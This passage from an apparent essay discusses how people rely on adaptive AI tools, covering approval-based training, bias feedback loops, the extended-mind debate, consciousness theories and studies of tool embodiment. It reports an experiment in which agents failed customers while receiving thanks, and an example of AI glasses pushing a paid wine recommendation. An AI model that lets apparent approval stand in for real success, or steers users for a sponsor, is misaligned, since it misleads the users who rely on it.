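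*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how badly approval can mislead when users cannot see the result. Kongsilp gave small language models 30 tasks a day, with simulated users who reacted to each attempt in words. At night, he trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate program that read only the user's request and reaction. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

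Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, but their reactions also cannot convey what they do not know. A programmer who relies on an agent and has stopped reading its code will leave its errors in place, and the agent's developer may count the surviving code as a success. As people check less, their acceptance becomes worse evidence of quality and therefore worse training data.

### A biased system and its users

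A system that learns people's mistakes can also pass them on. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each. Each person judged whether the faces in each of 100 arrays were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

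The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new arrays, where it exaggerated the bias. Finally, a new group of 50 people judged each array alone, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The figures for this group include only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer to that array.

| Who judged the faces | Judged "more sad" (per cent) |
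|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1 |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3 |
| New group before working with the network | 49.9 |
| New group in the last block of trials with the network | 61.4 |

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the labels were random, with 53 per cent of them "more sad", the faces would not help predict them, and a network would be right most often by always answering "more sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this slight imbalance, it did that. When they trained it on correct labels with the same imbalance, its bias stayed at three percentage points. Similarly, in the essay example, strong training turned a slight majority into something close to a rule.

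People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift. They changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements, compared with 33 per cent for disagreements with the network. When the researchers presented the network as another person, the final figure was 55.3 per cent, so people responded partly to the label "AI" and partly to the network's more biased answers.

An accurate system had the opposite effect in another experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots was travelling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they were learning from it rather than copying it. People who worked with a biased algorithm moved towards its errors and underestimated its influence on them.

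The researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's more biased answers, so they demonstrated each half of a feedback loop but not a bias that keeps growing as the loop repeats. How long the effect lasts is also unknown. The people who changed were not those whose answers had trained the network. This is usual when a developer pools data from many users, because some users' habits then reach others through the model. Each person may have little effect on the system even if it noticeably affects her.

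### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning means learning from new experience without losing earlier skills. As of late 2026, most commercial systems whose developers have described their training keep notes on individual users but update the model's parameters for everyone at once. ChatGPT stores memories about each user, but OpenAI changes the underlying model in separate releases, and it made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year. Cursor updates its models much more often, but it trains them on pooled data, and Jackson and colleagues were only exploring versions for particular organisations. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released new models every few months. Companies do not have to disclose these details, so some products may learn from use in ways outsiders don't know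 about.

Even at Cursor, use is only one source of a model's ability. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement over the previous version to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. These environments are simulated programming tasks, which a developer can produce without waiting for users to react.

Learning continuously from one person is difficult for a model. Single reactions are unreliable, and Jackson and colleagues report that their method needs large batches of data to make progress. One user supplies far fewer examples than all of Cursor's customers combined. Every change can also introduce faults, so a careful developer has to test each version before release.

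Neural networks also tend to lose old skills when they train on new material. Kongsilp used two common remedies, mixing old examples with the new ones and training only an adapter, which forgets less than a fully retrained model but also learns less. His models still deteriorated. When a model chose its own lessons, it improved at first and then declined, in some runs over a simulated year. In an online shopping test, a judge that counted polite resignation as success ruined three of five runs. A more cautious judge kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of the models that judged themselves, although their lessons still contained few failures.

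Kongsilp attributes this later decline to a shortage of lessons, since a judge that accepts only clear praise lets few through. Across 97 two-week runs in the shopping test, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended strongly to end with worse results (correlation −0.81). His models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

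## Coupling: when a machine counts as part of its user's mind

An AI system that stores notes about its user and adapts to her corrections may come to fit her better than anything else she owns. Some philosophers hold that a tool can fit its user so well that it becomes part of her mind, as her memory is. Others reply that using something to think does not make it part of the thinker. They have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly using the example of a paper notebook. The same arguments now apply to AI systems, but they don't always lead to the same conclusion.

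### How to measure tight coupling

Coupling is a matter of degree, and researchers can judge it by five properties. Influence is two-way if changing the machine changes what the user does next, and changing what she does changes the machine. Speed is how quickly each side responds relative to the pace of the task, since a two-second delay that wouldn't matter in writing a letter would be far too long in tennis. Constancy is the share of relevant occasions on which the tool is available and she uses it. Fit is how well the tool suits her in particular, which a researcher can test by giving her a copy set up for somebody else and measuring how much worse she does. Difficulty of replacement is how long she needs with a substitute to regain her old level of performance.

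These properties don't always occur together. Spectacles fit one person closely, but an optician can replace them within days. A standard keyboard isn't made for any particular person, yet a fast typist would need weeks to regain her speed on a different layout.

The user's impression is a poor substitute for such measurements. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) discusses a smart racket that adjusts its player's movements. The player may stop noticing the racket even while it does things she never intended.

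### The argument from Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. According to a footnote, Andy Clark believed this more strongly than David Chalmers did. The philosopher Gertler separates their argument into two parts, one about thinking as a process and a more contentious one about particular beliefs.

The first part uses the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a player takes about a second to turn a shape in her imagination, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen with a button, including the time to select the button. They found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers add an imaginary player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would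 count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that it should count too. Philosophers call the general rule the parity principle, which says that if a process would count as part of thinking when it happened inside the head, it also counts when it happens outside.

The second part compares two people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument then runs as follows:

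1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it.
2. Her stored information counts as a belief because of the way it guides what she does.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook guides what he does in the same way.
4. Being outside the skin is not in itself a relevant difference.
5. Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

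Few people reject the first premise, because without it Inga would lose nearly all her beliefs whenever she stopped thinking about them. The fourth premise prevents a critic from simply insisting that beliefs are in the head, which is the point in dispute. The second premise is a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Anyone who thinks that a belief also needs a particular biological basis will reject this premise.

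Whether the third premise holds depends on how closely one compares Otto and Inga. Otto has to find the page and read it, and Inga does not. Clark and Chalmers answer with a third character, Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She recalls the address less efficiently than Inga, but she clearly still believes it.

A critic can also say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers find this needlessly complicated, because it adds the notebook to every explanation of what he does. They imagine a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote down 51st Street, and they say he believes the museum is there. Their argument is persuasive as long as the notebook contains only what its owner wrote. If a prankster changed the entry overnight, the best explanation of why Otto went to the wrong street would have to mention the notebook.

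Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. The notebook is always available, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant. He can easily get the information in it. He endorses that information automatically when he finds it, as people usually do with their memories. He also consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there, but they are unsure whether a belief needs this fourth feature. Brief interruptions don't matter, since Otto showers without his notebook but Inga also loses access to her memories when she sleeps.

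They expect the claim to weaken gradually as these features disappear. Some files on a person's computer may qualify, but the internet probably fails on several counts unless its user is unusually dependent, skilled and trusting.

### Coupling and constitution

Constitution means being part of a process rather than just causing or influencing it. Two dancers respond to each other at every step, but one dancer's legs do not become part of the other's body. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, accuse Clark of ignoring this difference. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. On their reading, Clark considers only how the pencil interacts with a person, not what goes on inside it.

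Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. Defenders of the extended mind have two good answers to the joke. First, a part of a mind doesn't have to think. No single nerve cell in the mathematician's brain thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, but her nerve cells are still part of her mind. Second, the argument for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind is that it does the job of a memory. Coupling alone isn't enough, but it matters because an entry he could rarely find couldn't do that job.

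Critics then have to say what a notebook lacks. One answer is that its contents have no meaning of their own. The marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people have agreed how to read them, whereas Inga's brain states, on this view, need no such agreement to have meaning. Another answer is that a notebook doesn't work the way human memory does. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and a notebook has no such pattern. The second answer looks weak, because a person with an unusual memory would still remember things, as Lucy does. The first is harder to dismiss, but philosophers have no settled account of how brain states come to mean anything.

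In *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) defends the extended mind and reports that Adams and Aizawa accept it as a logical possibility but dispute that human minds actually extend this way.

A more cautious position is that thinking is embedded in its surroundings, meaning that it may depend heavily on tools but the tools stay outside the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that the two positions differ over whether some of those surroundings are literally parts of the mind. For many practical purposes this makes no difference. For example, both views lead to the same answer about how often to copy Otto's notebook, or what would happen to him if he lost it.

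### The mutual manipulability test

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, writes that the dispute has stalled because nobody can agree on what makes a process cognitive. Some philosophers have therefore tried to settle what makes something part of a process. Under their test, called mutual manipulability, a thing is part of a process if intervening on the thing changes the process and intervening on the process changes the thing. David Kaplan applied this test to extended cognition in 2012. Gillett et al. (2022) explain that philosophers need some such test to avoid "cognitive bloat", in which everything that affects a mind counts as part of it.

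Suppose a woman is doing long multiplication on paper. If a researcher erases a digit she has carried, her calculation goes wrong. If the researcher gives her a harder problem, she writes more figures on the paper. The paper passes both halves of the test. The temperature of the room passes only the first half, because extreme cold would disturb her calculation but a harder problem would not make the room warmer.

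However, she might switch on a lamp to read a harder sum. The lamp would then pass both halves of the test, but hardly anyone would call it part of her mind. Krickel describes a challenge of "trivial extendedness" and concludes that the test alone cannot settle whether minds extend.

The second half of the test is also hard to carry out cleanly. A researcher cannot change the woman's thinking directly, only the sum, the instructions or something in her brain, and the effect then reaches the paper through ordinary causes. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* argues that this need not be a problem, because continuous two-way causation can itself be a form of constitution. But people in close conversation also affect one another continuously. Clark and Chalmers accept that an unusually interdependent couple may hold some of each other's beliefs, but anyone who finds that absurd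 will also reject the repaired test.

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes applying the test to people who work with language models. Researchers would change a model's memory or training and look for changes in the person's reasoning, then change the person's goals and look for changes in the model's output and internal states. The proposal has no results yet, though Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments in effect did the first half, since changing the chatbot's answers changed people's own. A telephone helpline would probably pass both halves of the test. The proposal therefore also requires a high degree of integration on eight further dimensions, and it would have to rely mainly on these to distinguish a part of someone's mind from a source of advice.

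### A notebook, a speech decoder and an online assistant

The table applies the five properties and the condition of automatic endorsement to three cases. The second is the brain implant that lets a paralysed man speak at home. The third is an invented online assistant that keeps a woman's notes and answers questions about them.

| Property | Otto's notebook | Home speech interface | Online assistant |
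|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way influence | Yes, but it changes only when he writes | Yes, and its decoder adapts | Yes, and its provider also changes it |
| Speed | Seconds or longer | Fast enough for conversation | Usually seconds |
| Constancy | Nearly always with him | Much of the day, once carers connect it | Whenever the service is running |
| Fit to one person | He wrote every entry | Trained on his brain signals | Her notes are personal, the model is shared |
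| Difficulty of replacement | High without a copy | High for the whole system | Depends on whether she can export her notes |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | No, he checks and corrects the text | Varies with the user |

The speech interface is a weaker candidate than the notebook for holding any of the man's beliefs, even though its electrodes are in his brain. It takes over after he has decided what to say, roughly where nerves and muscles would in someone else. It does a little more than they do, because its language models guess the most likely words from uncertain sounds. The result of the mutual manipulability test depends on which activity the researcher chooses. The decoder passes as part of his speaking, because altering it would change his speech, and its output would change if he tried to say something else. It is much less clear that altering the decoder would change his thinking,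 since he could see that the words were wrong and correct them.

The assistant raises a problem that the notebook does not. Suppose it holds the woman's notes about her father's medicines, and she always follows its summary. Overnight the provider installs a new version of the model, and the summary now leaves out a warning. Her notes and brain are unchanged, but in the morning she will act differently. If her beliefs include whatever the assistant would tell her, the provider changed her beliefs while she slept.

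Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had put into his notebook, but they don't answer. Their fourth condition, past endorsement, would rule this out for both Otto and the woman, because neither ever endorsed the change. Whether belief requires past endorsement matters far more with an assistant than with an ordinary notebook. If belief does require it, the woman's own notes may be part of her memory, while the model that summarises them remains an outside adviser with access to them. This description seems more sensible because it explains both why she relies on the assistant and why she would be right to feel misled.

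Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, notes a related gap in the original conditions, which cover whether a person trusts a tool but not who keeps checking that it deserves trust. Oliveira adds a condition of "maintainability", which requires that people stay able to judge whether the tool still qualifies. This is good advice about which tools to adopt, but it is more doubtful as a condition on being part of a mind, because nobody can inspect her own brain to see whether her memory has become less reliable.

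### Automatic endorsement when the tool can be wrong

Automatic endorsement was harmless in Otto's case because he had written the entries himself and they did not change. If a tool can produce new errors, a user who endorses its output automatically will accept every one of them. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted even the chatbot's wrong answers most of the time. Judged by the third condition, they were treating its answers much as they treat their own memories, and doing so made their results worse.

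A tool can therefore meet the condition by working like a memory, even if its user is unwise to treat it as one. The more gullible the user, the more easily the tool meets it. This does not refute the extended mind thesis, since people also hold false beliefs because they misremember things. But it means that being part of someone's mind is not in itself a point in a tool's favour.

People usually have some sense of when their own memory is unreliable. Someone who half-remembers an address often feels unsure and looks it up. A better standard for a tool would be how well its user can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed correct advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. An ideal user would follow all the correct advice and none of the wrong, a difference of 100 points.

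*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and does not question it while everything seems to be going well. The driver endorses the app's directions by default, but can still doubt them when a street turns out to be closed. Default endorsement works better for navigation than for a medical summary, because the driver can see when the app has made this kind of mistake.

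In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) want developers to treat AI as part of the user's own cognition, but they warn against delegating to it without structure. They recommend that systems justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. Each gives the user a reason to stop and think. If these measures worked, the AI would fit Clark and Chalmers' third condition, that the user automatically endorses what the tool provides, less well, and the user would probably think better.

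### What philosophers claim for generative AI

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. People's long use of pens and books supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that a system that composes its own sentences belongs in the same category as a pen.

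Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think it does not. They compare older tools to a potter's clay, which shapes the work by the way it yields and resists. Generative AI, in their comparison, is like clay that starts shaping itself in anticipation of the potter's hands. They call the result "midtended" cognition, a blend of "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally creates something, and she keeps some sense that the work is hers.

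In their opening example, a speaker at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but that his writing is too… and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and goes on. An AI system that knew the speaker's opinions and style could supply words in the same way all day.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such systems along two dimensions, width and depth. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has read or written. Depth is how finely the system's contributions mix with the person's. When someone asks a chatbot for an email and receives a complete draft, the exchange is shallow and resembles a conversation. Midtended cognition begins when the person and the system alternate within a single sentence or drawing instead of exchanging complete pieces of work. Direct contributions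 to brain activity would be deeper still.

The two dimensions usefully separate knowing a person well from working closely with her. An assistant with years of her letters may still deliver finished drafts, while a simple autocomplete program suggests text at every word. However, the definition assumes that the system's contributions become part of the user's mind, which Adams and Aizawa deny, and it gives no independent way to tell when this has happened. The user's sense of authorship cannot be the test, since a politician may feel that a speech is hers although someone else wrote most of it.

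Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo recognize that this sense can mislead. In one of their examples, a diner hesitates over the wine list, and the AI in her glasses whispers the name of a wine she has liked before. She orders it and feels that it was what she wanted, but the wine's producer had paid for the recommendation. An assistant can therefore fit its user very well and still serve the interests of the company that tuned it.

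Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, makes the boldest claim. Zhao argues that an AI system that works with one person for long enough stops being a model of her thinking and becomes part of it, provided that it meets three conditions. The system must learn how this particular user decides, while she changes in ways that depend on this particular system, over a period that Zhao suggests should last at least six months. Changing the system must affect what she goes on to think or do, and affect her differently from other people. The system must also perform the mental function in question about as well as she does, including in new situations:

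φ(system) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(user)

Here φ is a score from 0 to 1 on tests of behaviour, and δ is the allowed shortfall. In Zhao's illustration, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy. If δ is 8 per cent, the system's accuracy has to reach 0.92 × 75, or 69 per cent.

Zhao builds on Clark and Chalmers' theory, but by these conditions their best-known example, Otto's notebook, is only a tool because it does not learn. Zhao places it on the lowest of five levels and says that integration begins at the third, with coding assistants and personal AI assistants as examples.

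Matching the user's performance is a strange requirement for a part of a mind. Otto's notebook is valuable because it does what he cannot. A system that makes a woman's decisions as she would could be an excellent stand-in for her without being part of her mind.

Zhao considers a similar objection, that even a perfect model of the weather is not weather. Zhao replies that a weather model sits outside the atmosphere, whereas an assistant in constant exchange with its user is inside the process it models. Zhao then challenges critics to name an observable difference between such a system and a genuine part of the user's mind. But a close colleague may also learn how the user decides, predict her choices and influence her every day. If the colleague is not part of her mind, the three conditions leave something out.

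The evidence is also thin. Zhao cites one study in which programmers reorganised their work around a coding assistant and another in which people's opinions shifted towards those of a language model. But Zhao concedes neither measured everything mutual adaptation requires. Elsewhere Zhao says companies which turn an employee's records into an AI agent satisfy all three conditions, then adds that current versions capture only a snapshot and belong on the lowest two levels.

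Still, Zhao proposes a helpful way to tell integration from deskilling. If a mental function has moved from the person to the system, the two together should do at least as well as she once did alone. If she has lost the skill and the system has not replaced it, they will do worse together on unfamiliar problems. Researchers would have to test her with the system as well as without it, which any study of deskilling already requires.

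### Why extended thinking need not mean extended consciousness

Clark and Chalmers accept that experiences may depend on the brain alone, and they do not claim that Otto's experience extends into his notebook. They point out that much of what counts as thinking, such as retrieving a memory, is not conscious.

Clark defended this position in *Spreading the Joy?* (2009). He suggested that consciousness may depend on very fast and precisely timed activity among nerve cells, and that the senses and muscles are too slow for the outside world to be part of that activity. He called the conclusion only probable, since it depends on how brains happen to work.

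Chalmers gave a different reason in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* (2019). He proposed that consciousness accompanies information that is directly available to guide everything a person does. The address in the notebook becomes available to Otto only after he has found the page and read it, and he then experiences the reading. Extended thinking of this kind always passes through perception and action, so the external part never has the direct availability that consciousness needs. The argument leaves open whether an implant that supplies information to the brain without using the senses might contribute to consciousness, but such an implant would be more like a new piece of brain than a notebook.

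Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a rule for when two joined systems would become one conscious subject. It assigns each system a quantity, Φ, for how much the whole constrains its own possible past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate Φ, a theorist imagines cutting the system where the cut would make the least difference, then works out how much of that constraint would be lost. If the two parts would behave exactly as before, Φ is zero and the system is not a single subject.

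The theory also rules out overlapping conscious systems. Where several candidates share parts, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's brain has a Φ of 40 and that her brain and a machine together have a Φ of 20. Her brain is the conscious system, and the machine is outside it. If a richer connection raised the combined Φ to 45, brain and machine together would become the conscious system, and her brain would no longer be conscious on its own. The change would happen suddenly, when the combined Φ passed 40, even if engineers improved the connection gradually.

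On this theory, such a merger with an ordinary digital computer is very unlikely. The theory's measure, Φ, depends on the physical wiring, whatever program is running. Each component of a conventional computer interacts with only a few others at a time, so the machine breaks up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay et al., 2024) argues that a computer could exactly reproduce the behaviour of a conscious system without being conscious as that system is. The conclusion might differ for a chip with a different physical design.

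The theory is highly controversial. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a big enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a person, and Tononi accepted this consequence. Functionalists also reject the theory's claim that two systems with the same organisation could differ in consciousness because of their hardware. But someone can be a functionalist about belief, as the argument about Otto requires, without deciding what consciousness depends on.

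### The woman who lost her implant

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness, or at least interests of some kind. If a notebook or an assistant has neither, damaging it can still be a serious wrong, but to its user rather than to it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with her person.

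Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, report the case of a woman with epilepsy who described her brain implant as part of herself. She had joined the first human trial of a device that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. It did not prevent seizures, but the warnings let her prepare for them, and she came to feel more capable and more in control of her life. The company behind the device ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. In interviews over six years, she described lasting distress and the loss of the person she had become.

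Her account is strong evidence of harm but weaker evidence that the implant was part of her mind, because a person can feel at one with something that is not part of her, and the researchers studied only one patient. Telakivi and colleagues point out that a person's agency may depend on a tool whether the tool is part of her thinking or only influences it. Taking away a tool that someone needs to plan her day can therefore be a grave harm in either case.

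The case also gives no reason to think the device had moral status. It could predict a seizure, but nothing suggests that it felt anything or had any interest in staying implanted. If the company had destroyed an identical implant that nobody had ever used, the loss would have been only financial. The obligations in such a trial are to the patients, and include deciding beforehand who will maintain the devices if the company fails.

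## Being taken for granted: what it means and how far AI has got

People take a tool for granted when it is unnoticed, habitual and expected. A tool is unnoticed if its user attends to her task and not to the tool, habitual if she no longer decides whether to use it, and expected if other people assume she has it when they make their plans. These conditions often occur separately. When all three hold, she notices the tool mainly when it fails. A tool can be taken for granted whether or not it is part of its user's mind.

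### Hammers, motors and telephones

The best-known account of the unnoticed tool comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, explain it with his example of a hammer. While the hammering goes well, a carpenter thinks about what she is building, and the hammer is "ready-to-hand". If the hammer is too heavy, or the board has a knot in the wrong place, she has to think about the hammer and the board, which have become "unready-to-hand". If she stops work and considers the hammer's weight or colour, it is "present-at-hand", an object with properties. Heidegger believed people spend most of their time dealing with ready-to-hand things.

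Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the PARC laboratory in California, wanted people to take computers for granted. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He attributed this to human psychology, since people stop noticing things they have learned well. An adult who glances at a street sign, for example, takes in its message without consciously reading it. Weiser's group was building networked computers of several sizes, from inch-wide tabs to wall displays, and aimed to put hundreds in every room.

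His other main example, the electric motor, disappeared in a different way. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors later made it possible to put many in one machine, and Weiser counted 22 in the manual of a typical car. Drivers don't notice these motors because they are out of sight and start when needed, not because drivers became skilled at using them. So a tool may go unnoticed because its user has practised with it, or because a designer has hidden it.

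Rich Ling, who studies mobile phones, is more interested in what people expect of one another. *Taken for grantedness* (Ling, 2012) compares the phone with the clock and the car, and describes four conditions that such a technology meets when it becomes embedded in society. It has a critical mass of users and a supporting ideology, meaning shared beliefs that justify its use. It has also changed the social ecology, the arrangements people live by, and people hold mutual expectations about its use. Once enough people kept the same clock time, for example, they could regard punctuality as a virtue and run trains to a timetable, and anyone who ignored the time let others down.

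*Mobile Technologies of Social Mediation* (2013), a listener's notes on one of Ling's talks, records his view that mobile phones were beginning to meet most of these conditions. People without a phone were at a disadvantage and created a problem for their friends. After the terrorist attack in Oslo, people called their closest contacts almost immediately and the next closest soon afterwards, even if they lived far from the city. People made about half of their calls to just two or three contacts, so a few friends and relatives may be enough to make a phone a necessity.

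### Spectacles, pacemakers and satellite navigation

People who wear spectacles put them on each morning out of habit and don't notice them for most of the day. Others do not generally expect them to have spectacles, although the law may require a short-sighted driver to wear them. A pacemaker is even less noticeable, but using one cannot be a habit because the user does nothing to operate it, and few people apart from her doctors may know that she has it. Drivers using satellite navigation, by contrast, must pay attention to it at every junction. Yet some switch it on even for familiar journeys, and a host who used to send directions may now send only an address.

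None of these devices has to learn from its user. An optician grinds a lens to a prescription, and the lens does not change afterwards. A simple pacemaker stimulates the heart when it detects no beat for a set time. A navigation program can calculate the same route for every driver. Learning may help a tool fit its user, but it can also make the tool harder to ignore, as spectacles would be if they changed strength every week. The volunteers who steered a cursor with their forearm muscles did worse when the decoder changed quickly.

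### A mouse that stops working

Dotov and colleagues tested Heidegger's account with a computer mouse. Participants used it to keep a fleeing dot near the centre of the screen while they counted backwards in threes. About 30 seconds into each trial, the pointer began to jump around its proper position. This lasted three seconds in one experiment and six in the other, and then the pointer worked normally again.

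In the first experiment, the researchers tracked the hand movements of six students and measured how strongly the fluctuations in the hand's acceleration were related over time. They added the accelerations into a running total, divided it into stretches of *n* measurements, and removed the straight-line trend from each. The typical size of what remained, *F*(*n*), grows roughly as

*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^α

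An α of 0.5 means the fluctuations are unrelated to earlier ones, and a higher value means they are related over long periods. The value fell while the mouse malfunctioned and recovered afterwards, although it stayed slightly above 0.5 throughout. Dotov and colleagues interpret the higher value as a sign that the hand and mouse were working as a single system, which the fault disrupted.

In the second experiment, nine people counted more slowly while the mouse was malfunctioning, as they would if it were drawing their attention. This evidence is indirect, because the fault also made the game harder, which might slow the counting even of someone who had been aware of the mouse all along. Dotov and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. They also see support for the idea of the extended mind in the results, but a change in hand movements shows only how closely the person and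 the mouse were coupled.

### Whether the brain treats a tool as part of the body

A common explanation for why people stop noticing a tool they are using is that the brain absorbs it into its representation of the body. The most influential evidence is an experiment on macaque monkeys that Atsushi Iriki and colleagues published in 1996. *Tool-use* (Martel, Cardinali and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers recorded brain cells that responded both to touch on the hand and to objects the monkey saw near it. After the monkeys had spent a few minutes using a rake to pull in food that was out of reach, the cells also responded to objects seen along the length of the rake.

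The monkeys needed about two weeks of training to use the rake, according to *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, but the change in their cells was brief. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* reports that the change faded when the monkeys reached for food by hand instead. Iriki's group concluded that the monkeys' brains had incorporated the rake into the body, but Martel and colleagues think the cells registered a change in the space within the animal's reach.

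Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues found more direct evidence of a change in body representation in 2009. They recorded people reaching for and grasping an object with a bare hand, before and after ten minutes of using a mechanical grabber. Afterward, people's arms took longer to reach top speed, and that speed was lower, much as in people with naturally longer arms. The opening of their fingers did not change. When asked to point to where they had felt a touch on the arm, they pointed as if the wrist and elbow were farther apart than before.

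People can be unaware of this change. *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action* describes a later experiment in which blindfolded participants also moved as if their arms had grown, but their explicit estimates of their forearm length stayed the same.

Practice seems to make such changes happen more readily. Martel and colleagues describe an experiment in which sighted people explored a room blindfolded with a cane for a few minutes. The space that their brains treated as close to the hand expanded towards the tip of the cane, but it had shrunk back by the next day. Blind people who used a cane every day showed the expansion as soon as they held one, but not when they held only a handle of the same weight.

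Martel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers moved a needle towards a person's hand or the tool she was holding and measured how much her skin sweated. After she had used the tool, her response to the needle changed along the tool's whole length. This counts against some researchers' argument that using a tool merely draws attention to its tip.

The neuroscientist Tamar Makin and her colleagues have challenged the idea that practised users come to represent a tool as a body part, though their earlier results seemed to support it. *Artificial limb representation in amputees* reported that people who relied more on an artificial limb had more activity in the brain's hand-selective visual areas when they saw pictures of such limbs. But these areas overlap with areas that respond to tools, so the greater activity does not show that the brain treats the limb as a hand.

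Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020), in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, therefore compared patterns of brain activity. They scanned 32 people missing a hand and 24 people with two hands looking at pictures of hands, tools and two kinds of artificial limb. Cosmetic limbs look like hands, and active limbs, such as hooks, can grip. In people with two hands, the pattern for cosmetic limbs was closest to the one for hands, and the pattern for active limbs was closest to the one for tools. In people missing a hand, the patterns for the two kinds of limb were closest to each other, as if artificial limbs had become their own category.

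This grouping was stronger in people who used an artificial limb more (correlation 0.43). Use had almost no relation to how far the brain represented the limbs as hands rather than tools (correlation −0.03). Users' brains also distinguished their own artificial limb from hands more sharply than two-handed people's brains distinguished a similar-looking limb from hands.

*Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result in people who regularly collected rubbish with a long-handled litter picker. Seven of these experts and 12 novices watched videos of objects being grasped by a hand, a litter picker or tongs. The experts' brains distinguished the litter picker from the hand more strongly than the novices' brains did, and the difference was significant for five of the seven experts individually.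 The experts' brains also distinguished the tongs from the hand more strongly, so the experts may have learned something about grasping tools in general.

Seven experts is a very small group, and they watched videos instead of using the tool. Schone and colleagues acknowledge that the videos did not activate the brain areas most directly involved in movement and touch, and that those areas might represent the tool differently. *Against cortical reorganisation* makes a similar point about this research but argues that separate representations of hands and tools would make sense, because a pencil has little in common with a hand and using a pencil draws on other abilities, such as language.

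These findings are compatible with Cardinali's. For a few minutes after someone uses a grabber, her brain can plan a longer reach and still classify the grabber as a grabber. Neither kind of experiment measured whether people noticed the tool during use. What people say about their own equipment also varies. Most wheelchair users in one survey described the chair as part of their body, according to Martel and colleagues, whereas Maimon-Mor and Makin found that people missing a hand were generally neutral about such statements. A tool probably doesn't have to feel like part of the body to go unnoticed. This matters for AI because most AI systems have no handle to hold and do not extend anyone's reach.

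### How AI drops out of attention

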